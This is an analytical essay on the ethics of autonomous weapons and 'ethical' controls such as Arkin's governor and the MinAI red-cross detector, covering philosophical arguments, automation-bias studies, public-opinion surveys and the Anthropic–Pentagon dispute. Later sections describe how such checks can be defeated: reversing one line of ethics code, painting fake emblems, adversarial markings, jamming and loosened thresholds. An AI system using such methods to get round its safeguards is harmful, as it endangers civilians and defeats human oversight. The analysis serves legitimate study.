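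Asaro compares war with the courts. Judges make mistakes, and a program might one day make fewer. He would still not let the program replace them, however well it performed, because people on trial have a right to question the rules and the way the court applies them, and to have a human being consider what they say.

The comparison with a trial is imperfect. A defendant can speak and appeal, while a soldier asleep in a barracks gets no hearing from the artillery crew that shells it, and the crew may never think about him. Asaro could rightly reply that somebody at least chose this barracks on this night, but that is much less consideration than a trial offers, and it is not so different from what an officer does when he sends a drone into an area he has checked for civilians.

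Asaro's argument about how people apply the law is stronger. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, they do so when an act is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night might be planting a bomb or clearing a ditch. Asaro thinks a soldier has to interpret the whole situation to apply these tests, and that turning them into a sorting rule would change what the law demands.

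Asaro wants the person who decides to have time, training and enough information, and to answer for the decision. He does not think a person's mere presence is enough, because someone who presses a button for each target on a scrolling list, with no time to think, may be no better than an automaton.

If software did learn to recognize civilians better than soldiers can, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers. In principle this keeps the whole benefit of the software's accuracy, but people can ignore good advice, as the trainee officers in the Australian experiment may have done.

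Moor's distinction between competence and permission explains why evidence about performance cannot settle this dispute. If Arkin proved that robots kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, he would have shown that they were competent, and Asaro could accept all of his data and still deny them permission. But Moor's example, a robot that chooses a person's meals, is an easier case than war, because someone who insists on choosing her own dinner has to eat it herself if she chooses badly. If soldiers made more mistakes than robots and an army still insisted on human decisions, civilians would be harmed by the additional mistakes.

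### The idealized soldier

Heller (2023), a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that critics of autonomous weapons have in mind an idealized soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, is immune to fear and anger, and reliably does what he means to do. Decades of psychological research have found that people are not like this, least of all in danger. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers ever will.

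Two years later, Heller (2025) answered his critics more cautiously in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He holds that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if the weapon can follow the law there at least as well as soldiers do, and that the state must show this. He thinks weapons may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in cities it may take decades or never happen.

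He also disagrees with Asaro about what the law requires. He says most of its rules depend on what a soldier can see, not on what anyone intends. A man in enemy uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and a man who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks soldiers could not follow the law without it. He allows for exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. The man digging beside the road is probably another, and so is the gravely wounded soldier Sparrow describes, who is no longer a lawful target although he has not signaled surrender and looks much like someone lying in ambush.

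Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that engineers tend to build and test these systems on limited data, some of it synthetic, and that comparing people with machines is unproductive. The legal scholar Marta Bo points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller accepts this concern as legitimate, but thinks laboratory studies and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy partly fill the gap. He adds that soldiers are also hard to test, because no exercise can make them truly afraid of dying.

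This is a good answer to anyone who claims that machines will always perform worse than people, but not to Asaro, who accepts that soldiers and judges make mistakes. Against critics like him, Heller argues that it is ethically problematic to reject a weapon even if it would kill fewer civilians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians in 1,000 attacks and a robot would kill 12. Forbidding the robot would mean eight more wrongful deaths, unless the soldiers could do equally well by using the robot's sensors, as Asaro proposes.

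Submarines have to hide, so they cannot keep in touch with an operator, and air combat can depend on decisions made in seconds. But few civilians are present in either case, so the eight lives would seldom be at stake. Civilians are mostly in cities, where Heller himself doubts that robots will match soldiers any time soon. The hardest cases probably involve drones over land when the enemy is jamming their radio links. An army may then have to choose between a drone that decides alone and a cruder weapon, such as unguided artillery, and following Asaro's duty could lead to more deaths if the army fired the artillery.

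### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow concedes more to Arkin than Asaro does. He thinks robots hunting submarines, aircraft or tanks in a limited area might identify targets very reliably, perhaps better than people. His argument in *Robots and Respect* is separate from his better-known one about responsibility, and concerns the enemy soldiers the weapon is supposed to kill.

Sparrow begins with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him as a subject, in a way he could recognize. A soldier who shoots an enemy because the enemy is fighting him can meet this condition. When a robot selects the target, it seems nobody has decided whether this particular man should live or die, and Sparrow finds this absence of human intention profoundly disrespectful.

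He then raises the best objection himself. If a robot is not a moral agent, the officer who uses it does the killing, and the question is whether she respects the people she sends it to attack. She does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates. This view again treats weapons as tools, and Sparrow thinks it may well be correct for many autonomous weapons.

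But he notices that the more defenders praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions without an operator, the harder it is to believe that the robot merely carries out an officer's intention. This is a problem for the ethical governor, which may change the attack it reviews. It is less of a problem for MinAI, because the person who picked the target still intended any killing that follows.

Sparrow's final argument therefore depends on convention. Armies treat mutilating an enemy's corpse as a war crime because of what it expresses, even though the dead cannot suffer. Societies differ on what counts as mutilation, but nearly all recognize a duty to respect the dead. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill someone currently has a similar meaning, and he cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to the idea. Defenders say that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a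 robot or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow answers that if the robot is the officer's tool, it is her means of killing, and people can object to that means whatever missile it carries.

He admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but thinks it still justifies a treaty. It also means that most evidence about performance doesn't bear on his argument. People who want to see robots in action before judging them are looking at the weapons' effects, while he objects to using them at all. So Heller may be wrong to call him a "soft" deontologist (someone whose moral rules can give way to good enough results) and to assume that he would change his mind if the robots turned out to be careful.

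Sparrow still wants a ban, but in Jacobin's September 2026 interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* he was not convinced that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous. People had decided that it would attack gas cylinders and which gas station to send it towards, so there was "not an enormous amount of choice going on there". He also finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. He is more troubled that machines are making more and more of the decisions about targets.

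This makes his objection a matter of degree, which fits his earlier argument, since a weapon that chooses very little carries out its user's intention more or less unchanged. It also means that the worst reported case of killing by an autonomous drone may be a poor example of what he objects to. The people who aimed a drone at a gas station in a city showed little respect for anyone nearby, and they would have shown no more by steering it all the way to the target.

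The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, on the ground that machines should not decide who lives or dies. That principle makes no exception for machines that decide well, so a weapon with a governor would still be banned. Because the ban is limited to weapons directed at people, it would not cover missile defences or anti-tank mines, which hardly anyone finds disturbing. Depending on its wording, it might not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone either, since the drone's targets were propane tanks.

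### Fair risks and familiar weapons

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answer both kinds of objection by treating the robot as an engineered system, much as Lucas does. They start with the example of a bridge, which engineers build to withstand a certain load and a certain flood, because a standard that ruled out every possible collapse would be absurdly expensive. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. A weapon's tolerance level would include how reliably it must attack only combatants, and the question is whether that level may ever be less than perfect.

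Counting deaths alone, as Arkin tends to do, would make this easy. Simpson and Müller think it also matters who bears the risk. They work through several policies, two of them from the philosopher James Lenman, for a population of 20 million in which everyone starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
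| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | none for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F kills fewer people than E, but it unfairly makes a million people five times likelier to die than before, for the sake of everyone else. Under policy G, half the population gains more than the other half, but nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller think using robots could resemble policy G. An army with robots removes its own soldiers from danger, and civilians on the other side also face less risk than before, though still some. Policy H would be fairer still, but robots cannot spread the risk equally.

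They conclude that an army may use robots only if the robots expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk is as low as technology allows. They think some robots could meet both conditions in the air, underwater, or on a border where armoured vehicles are easy to tell from civilian ones. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban." They present these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and leave open whether robots would make war too likely.

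If a red-cross detector would save civilians at reasonable cost, an army that left it out would break the rule requiring the lowest feasible risk. Galliott and Scholz reach much the same conclusion about MinAI, but Simpson and Müller reach it without calling any part of the weapon ethical. The rule could even favour Asaro, because if soldiers with good software made fewer mistakes than robots alone, an army that could use those soldiers but sent the robots would not be taking all reasonable precautions.

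The weak point of this argument is the risk it takes as its starting point. Simpson and Müller compare enemy civilians to villagers whose valley floods, and the robots to a dam that might burst but is less dangerous than the floods. The council that builds the dam did not cause the floods, but the army that uses the robots is also responsible for the danger from its soldiers. Sparrow makes a similar point about villagers in Pakistan who reportedly preferred drone strikes to a ground campaign by their own country's army. Their preference may be rational, but he calls such consent coerced because they could choose only between dangers. The comparison with the dam is reasonable if the war is just and will happen anyway, but in an unjust war the army has no right to impose even the smaller risk.

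Simpson and Müller reply to the argument from respect that people will get used to robots. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines at first and soon stopped noticing them. Artillery gunners kill people they never see, and only someone nostalgic for chivalry now thinks this dishonourable. Simpson and Müller accept that many people feel a special horror at the thought of a machine hunting them, and that this horror might justify giving up the technology if it lasted, but they expect it to fade. Sparrow's case would fade with the horror, because it rests on what people currently find disrespectful.

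Sparrow could say that this is why he wants a treaty now, while the revulsion is strong, and Simpson and Müller observe that giving up a weapon is easier before anyone depends on it. But their reply gives the legitimation worry a stranger form. Making delegation seem acceptable does not normally make it acceptable, but it can if respect depends on convention. An ethical governor that helped the public get used to armed robots would weaken the revulsion on which Sparrow's objection rests, even if the governor never spared anyone. Asaro's argument does not have this weakness, because his duty not to delegate would still hold after everyone had stopped minding.

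## Can an added ethical check leave civilians worse off?

Simpson and Müller's rule would oblige an army to fit a red-cross detector to its missiles if the detector saved civilians at reasonable cost. Defenders of ethical controls usually assume that such a device does save civilians. According to the protection reply, a limited ethical capacity can only reduce wrongful harm. Even one kind of case in which the check makes things worse would disprove this. Whether the claim is true depends on what the weapon is compared with and how people behave once they have it.

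### Three comparisons

Suppose a missile is flying towards a building that a commander has chosen. Just before impact, its software detects a red cross that the target data did not mention, and the missile aborts. The people inside are better off than they would have been without the software. The check can only cancel attacks that the missile would otherwise have completed. If the detector misses the red cross, the people inside die as they would have anyway. If it mistakes a red awning for a red cross, the army wastes a missile.

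The protection reply is therefore strongest when a weapon with a veto-only check such as MinAI is compared with the same weapon without it. Even then, it is a slight overstatement to say that the check can only help civilians. The missile that aborted because of an awning might have destroyed a rocket launcher that was about to fire on a town. An aborted missile also has to come down somewhere, and it could hit civilians there. If false alarms are rare, neither problem seems likely to outweigh the benefit.

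Engineers can also vouch for a veto-only check more easily. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) write that a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. Engineers can then guarantee that certain behaviour will never occur. If a machine interprets its own rules, they can only guarantee that it will always take certain things into account. Their example is a floor-cleaning robot that reasons about toddlers on stairs. It might be safer than today's cleaners, but nobody could promise that it would never push a child down the steps. Engineers can guarantee that a veto-only check will never start an attack, but not that it will spot every hospital.

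The ethical governor can leave some civilians worse off because it can replace a proposed attack with a different one. In the convoy simulation, its new release position may well have been the better choice, but the people in the taxi might have survived if the governor had not changed the attack.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects that Arkin's governor is a bottleneck that slows a weapon down and may block legitimate attacks. In his design, the software uses sensor data about a target to build a digital "key" that can either lock the weapon or fire it. One of his rules lets the weapon attack when it has learned by observation that a target is hostile. Musandu warns of "induced attacks", in which tampering or deception makes the weapon fire. A check that can only block firing cannot cause such an attack.

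The protection reply is harder to defend when the alternative is a weapon under human control, because a drone with a governor may still be more dangerous to civilians than a pilot. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that comparing a machine's test score with a soldier's cannot settle this, because reliability depends on where a weapon is used and by whom. An anti-radiation missile flies to the strongest radio source it finds, so it will predictably hit a civilian transmitter if someone launches it near one. The article blames the user for that, and recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. The reliability of an ethical check also depends on place and user. A detector that finds nearly every red cross on a test range may miss many in a snowstorm, and crews will use the weapon differently depending on whether they know this.

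An added check can leave civilians worse off when the alternative is no attack. A commander who would have called off a strike near a hospital may go ahead because the missile has a red-cross detector. A nurse killed by that missile would have lived if the army had never installed the detector. Calling off an attack can also lead to deaths, for instance if the enemy unit next to the hospital goes on to shell a village, but without the detector the commander would have judged the strike not worth the risk.

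### The arithmetic

A simple formula shows how a check can help or harm:

*wrongful attacks carried out = N × w × (1 − h) × (1 − s)*

Here *N* is the number of proposed attacks, *w* is the share that would be wrongful, *h* is the share of wrongful attacks that people stop, and *s* is the share of the remaining wrongful attacks that the check stops. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose commanders propose 1,000 attacks, 100 of them wrongful, and people stop 60 of those. An ethical check that stops half of the remaining 40 would leave 20. The next table shows what happens if people change their behaviour because of the check.

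| Case | N | w | h | s | Wrongful attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 40 |
| Check, and people behave as before | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Check, and commanders propose twice as many attacks | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Check, and operators relax | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Check, more attacks and relaxed operators | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 80 |

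Relaxed operators alone can leave civilians worse off only if the check catches a smaller share of wrongful attacks than the operators used to. Even if operators stopped paying attention altogether, so that *h* fell to zero, more than 40 of the 100 wrongful attacks would get through only if the check caught fewer than 60. The same reasoning applies when an army replaces human approval with an autonomous weapon. With *s* at 0.5, the weapon would carry out 50 wrongful attacks, compared with 40 under human approval alone and 20 under human approval with the check.

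There is no such limit on the harm from extra attacks. It also takes fewer of them to cancel the benefit of a narrow check, because *s* can be much lower than a detector's score in tests. Suppose a detector recognizes 95 percent of red crosses, but only one in ten of the wrongful attacks that people miss would hit something marked with one. Then *s* is 0.095, and the check prevents about 4 of the 40 wrongful attacks. Commanders would cancel that gain by attacking about 10 percent more often. MinAI is the safest design if everything else stays the same, but its benefit is probably also the smallest, so the fewest extra attacks would cancel it.

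The formula also understates the harm from extra attacks. It omits civilian deaths from lawful attacks, which the check is meant to allow. Commanders who feel reassured may add attacks in riskier places, such as city centres, which would raise *w* as well.

### Operators who trust the machine

Nobody seems to have measured *h* or *s* for a weapon with an ethical check. The closest evidence on *h* comes from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems.

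Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After most answers, they received a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and participants could then change their answer.

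People changed their answers to follow the adviser in about 23 percent of rounds. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who got every practice round wrong followed the AI more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people who got every one right. These differences are modest. Changing an answer is also correct when the advice is right, so most of these figures measure how much people relied on the adviser, not whether they relied on it too much.

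For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. After adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI, they estimate that cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent.

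This suggests that training can keep *h* from falling far, but the cadets were volunteers, and three years separated the two surveys. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the description is true, but it means that officers can also defer to a check whose good reputation is undeserved.

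Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust the bigger problem. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which cadets had the right answer from the start and had nothing to change. The cadets' figure is a share of 516 rounds, and they had only about 520 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind.

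Neither experiment tests the mistake that a veto-only check is most likely to cause, which researchers call an error of omission. An operator who would normally look twice at a building might see no warning, assume the building is not protected, and fire. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure such errors, but they cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this also holds for weapons, the greatest danger may be a detector that works well in exercises, wins the crew's trust, and then fails somewhere new.

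In the Australian experiment with trainee officers, by contrast, labels from a simulated targeting aid made no significant difference to whom they shot. All three experiments used pictures or video clips, and none put a participant in danger.

Evidence from real weapons comes mostly from accidents. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to the organization's practice of leaving the automatic settings on. The friend-or-foe system may be the closest thing to MinAI in service, since armies install it to keep a weapon from hitting something it must not hit. The accidents show that crews can fail to catch an error in such a system, but not that they would have been more careful without it.

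The crew of the warship Vincennes made the opposite mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A veto based on that identification, rather than advice, would have saved the passengers unless the crew had overridden it.

### More attacks

Software can increase the number of attacks. The American military's Maven Smart System finds possible targets in sensor data and passes them to commanders. Kahn and colleagues report that a team of twenty in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly did in minutes what used to take hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in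 a short time.

Maven speeds up targeting for reasons unrelated to ethics, so it is not evidence that an ethical check would make commanders attack more. It does show that *N* can grow by far more than the doubling in the invented example. The two effects may also be hard to separate in practice, because some companies, such as Athena AI, advertise better compliance with the law and faster targeting in the same product. If such a product stopped half of the remaining wrongful attacks but tripled the number of attacks, the total would rise from 40 to 60.

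### Changing one line of code

An ethical check could also do harm if somebody changed it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily this can happen with a robot that works out how to help people.

The experiment was a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. Two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, stood in a small arena with two buttons on the floor. One played the human, who did not know which button was correct. The other was the assistant, which did know. About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It simulated where each action would leave both players, and gave each player a score:

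*q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))*

Here *d* is the player's final distance from the wrong button, so ending up far from it gives a score near 1. The assistant then carried out the action with the best result, provided the best was clearly better than the worst. Vanderelst and Winfield ran the game with three versions of the line of code that defined "best":

| Version | What the assistant maximized | What it did |
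|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human chose |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the correct one |

The same ability to predict what people will do served all three purposes. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Winfield called the few lines of code that hold a robot's ethical rules a single point of vulnerability, open to trickery, accidents and hackers.

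For weapons, the result matters most if the ethical software chooses between actions, as the assistant's did. Arkin's governor also searches for the least harmful release position, so a programmer could make it search for the most harmful one by replacing "least" with "most". Arkin's two-person rule for changing the stored laws of war protects against a lone hacker but not against an army that wants the change.

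If someone reversed a veto-only check in the same way, it would cancel the attacks it should allow and allow the ones it should cancel. The check would be useless, but in the invented example it would still let through no more than the 40 wrongful attacks that would have happened without it. Its parts could do more damage if used elsewhere. Software that recognizes red crosses could guide a missile towards them, and an attacker could use a list of hospital coordinates to target hospitals. The open access to code and images that Galliott and Scholz propose would also save a hostile army from having to train its own detector.

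The extra danger is probably small. An army that wants to bomb hospitals can find them on a map, and one that wants a detector can train its own, as the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone did for propane tanks. Anyone who can rewrite a weapon's ethical software can presumably rewrite its targeting software too. Nobody has reported an attack on the ethical software of a real weapon, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed their own robots in a laboratory. They considered making a robot check its rules against a secure server and shut down if they did not match, but thought this would not stop a determined designer. They concluded that preventing misuse is a matter for law, not engineering.

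### Fake red crosses

An enemy who knows that a missile aborts when it detects a red cross has a reason to paint one on his ammunition depot. If MinAI cancels the attack, the depot survives, which hurts the army but does not directly harm civilians. Civilians would be harmed later, if commanders stopped trusting the emblem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a city has 10 real hospitals and an enemy paints crosses on 50 depots. Only one in six marked buildings is then a hospital, and planners may start to approve strikes on them with less care.

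Galliott and Scholz answer that falsely marking a depot as a hospital violates the laws of war, an offense called perfidy, and might even help the attacker. A distinctive symbol is easy to spot from the air, and an army could ask the Red Cross whether the marked building is really a hospital. Planners who identified the fake in advance could still strike the depot, because MinAI ignores emblems they expected. The weapon would also log each aborted attack for later review.

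Letting planners classify a marked site as fake works well for buildings that an army has time to investigate, but less well for a truck that is painted with a red cross overnight. It also returns the decision to people who may be losing trust in the emblem, and MinAI cannot protect a real hospital that they have wrongly classified as fake.

Deception could also hide a real emblem. Galliott and Scholz mention markings that look like weathering to people but prevent software from recognizing the symbol. They also mention crosses that a missile's camera could detect but people could not see. The evidence for both tricks comes from image-recognition experiments, such as the altered stop signs, not from weapons. Galliott and Scholz doubt that one trick could fool a detector at every angle and distance and in all lighting.

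Their answer to a direct attack on the detector is less convincing. They argue that a target that jams or damages the missile's sensors to defend itself is not behaving like a humanitarian site, so the missile does not need the check. But jamming covers an area, so an air-defence unit that jams every missile over a district also jams any heading by mistake for a nearby clinic. The designers would have to decide what a missile does when its sensors are jammed. If it aborts, any enemy with a jammer can stop it, and if it strikes as ordered, the clinic loses its protection.

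### Pressure to loosen the limits

An ethical check that works can still lose its effect if the army that owns it finds it inconvenient. The best-documented recent dispute over limits on military AI began in early 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In January the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

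Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. He said the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, call it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards.

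The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, cancelled its contracts with the company and barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department argued that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

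The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government's actions were unlawful retaliation. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the record justifying them as "slim". On 25 September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not decided whether to grant one by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

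The limits in this dispute were terms of a contract. According to the D.C. Circuit, the dispute began with a refusal to "contractually authorize" the two uses. It is therefore only indirect evidence of what an army would do to a governor, a module in a weapon that cancels attacks. It does show that a military may punish a supplier for insisting on a limit that the military says it has no plans to cross. A manufacturer might well get the same treatment if it built missiles that would not attack certain targets and withheld the means to change this.

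But the demand was for any lawful use, which would threaten some ethical checks much more than others. MinAI blocks little that the law allows, so it should survive such a demand, apart from complaints about false alarms. The governor is more at risk because it blocks even lawful attacks unless an order explicitly requires them. An army that resented limits stricter than the law would probably remove the governor first.

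Armies can also loosen a check without removing it. They could raise the civilian harm that the governor's table allows, or lower the certainty it requires from 95 percent to 80. MinAI has fewer settings, but its detector still needs a confidence threshold for aborting, and a commander tired of false alarms has a reason to raise it. Outsiders would find such changes harder to notice than a cancelled contract.

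Removing a check can leave civilians worse off than before it was installed. Suppose commanders in the invented example double their attacks because of the check, and the army later switches it off but keeps attacking at the new rate. People still stop 60 percent of the 200 wrongful attacks, but the other 80 go ahead, compared with 40 before the army installed the check.

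## Has the promise of ethical weapons made delegation more acceptable?

The commanders in the invented example doubled their attacks because an ethical check reassured them. Critics who worry about legitimation suspect that the promise of ethical weapons has a similar effect on whole countries. If they are right, the effect should show up in opinion surveys, military-funded research, or the arguments that governments and companies use to defend the weapons.

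The promise of ethical weapons can make delegation more acceptable only if people who hear that a weapon is ethical conclude that it will behave better than other weapons, and that belief makes them more willing to see it used. Critics must also show that people trust the weapon to do more than it can.

### Opinions about robots that follow the rules

The Army contract that paid for Arkin's governor also paid for an opinion survey. Moshkina and Arkin, in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, write that this half of the project asked whether researchers could "understand, define, and shape expectations regarding battlefield robotics". A critic could read "shape" as a sign that the governor's designers also hoped to influence what the public would accept, but the word may mean less than that, because the survey only asked questions.

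Moshkina and Arkin recruited people through robotics newsletters and conferences, online discussion groups, and magazines such as the Economist, and closed the survey in October 2007. They also emailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 answered. They collected 430 usable questionnaires, more than half of them from people with experience in robotics research. Because the participants chose to take part, Moshkina and Arkin treated most of the results as a rough picture.

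They asked whether it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot controlled by a soldier, or an autonomous robot in six roles, such as guarding prisoners and direct combat. The table gives the percentage of respondents who found each acceptable, averaged over the roles.

| Group | Human soldier | Robot controlled by a soldier | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 92 | 82 | 62 |
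| Military | 87 | 79 | 55 |
| Robotics researchers | 86 | 74 | 53 |
| General public | 80 | 70 | 43 |
| Everyone | 85 | 73 | 51 |

Eighty-five percent accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance, but only 30 percent accepted one for crowd control, where it would be among civilians.

Moshkina and Arkin's survey cannot show whether the promise of lawful conduct made people more accepting, because every question about an autonomous robot's roles described it as "operating under the same rules of engagement as for a human soldier". They never asked about a robot without such rules, so nobody can tell how much of the 51 percent was due to that wording.

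The figure is probably also a little too high. Of the 87 people who left the questionnaire incomplete, 43 percent stopped when these questions began, and Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable. If everyone who stopped there would have rejected autonomous robots, acceptance would fall from 51 to about 47 percent.

Some years later, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons, that nearly 40 percent of all respondents were strongly opposed, and that 53 percent supported the new campaign for a ban. These results can't be compared directly with the 43 percent of Arkin's public who accepted law-abiding robots, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

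### What changes people's minds

Horowitz tested whether opposition like this depends on the circumstances. In an American experiment he published in 2016, 48 percent of people opposed autonomous weapons at baseline. Opposition fell to 27 percent when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz's experiment had led people to think only about practical advantages, with no mention of moral concerns or unwanted side effects. In her view, he had measured "the conditions under which people will deviate from baseline moral concerns". In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz called Carpenter's own survey path-breaking and the starting point for his article.

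Her criticism is fair if the aim is to find out what people's consciences tell them. But to assess the worry about legitimation, we need to know when people set aside their moral concerns. Horowitz's result shows that a favourable description can persuade roughly two in five opponents to stop objecting. However, people in a survey have to take the description as true, while voters can doubt the same claim from a defence ministry.

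*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports the experiment closest to the critics' concern. The Prague researchers Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested three worries about autonomous weapons on a large sample of Americans: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that it is unclear who answers for the harm, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapon made more errors than one operated by a human. Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!* reports that people quickly came to favour the autonomous weapon when the scenario gave it a lower risk of hitting the wrong target. Reminders about a commander's responsibility or about dignity had little effect.

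This is awkward for Sparrow, whose objection rests on what people find disrespectful. The reminders may have done little because people already had dignity in mind, but we would not expect people who found killing by machine deeply disrespectful to change their minds so easily when they heard that the machine was more accurate.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes a later experiment that the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentifying targets affected opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents supported the weapons more than the others did.

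A larger survey suggests that people's views of military AI depend a lot on their views of AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted in January 2026. The questions covered six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, with different degrees of automation. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

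The belief that AI is beneficial was the strongest predictor of support across all six uses, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions differed from others mainly in being less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force. To the surprise of Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind.

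These are correlations, so they do not show that liking AI causes people to accept armed AI. If it does, pleasant experiences with chatbots may do more than Arkin's writing to make autonomous weapons acceptable, and the public may come to accept them without ever hearing of an ethical governor.

Researchers have studied error rates, the safety of soldiers, the type of enemy and, in *AI on the Battlefield?*, the fear of external threats. As far as the published accounts show, nobody has varied the ethical description by telling some people that a weapon has a conscience and others that the same weapon has a filter. Critics claim that the word "ethical" leads people to believe a weapon makes fewer mistakes, and that this belief makes them more willing to accept it. The Prague results support the second part of this claim, but the first remains untested.

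The nearest evidence on the first half comes from the West Point cadets who changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers told them an AI adviser had been extensively tested. The adviser was no more accurate, so the description alone changed what they did. But "extensively tested" is a more specific claim than "ethical", and officers may dismiss the vaguer word.

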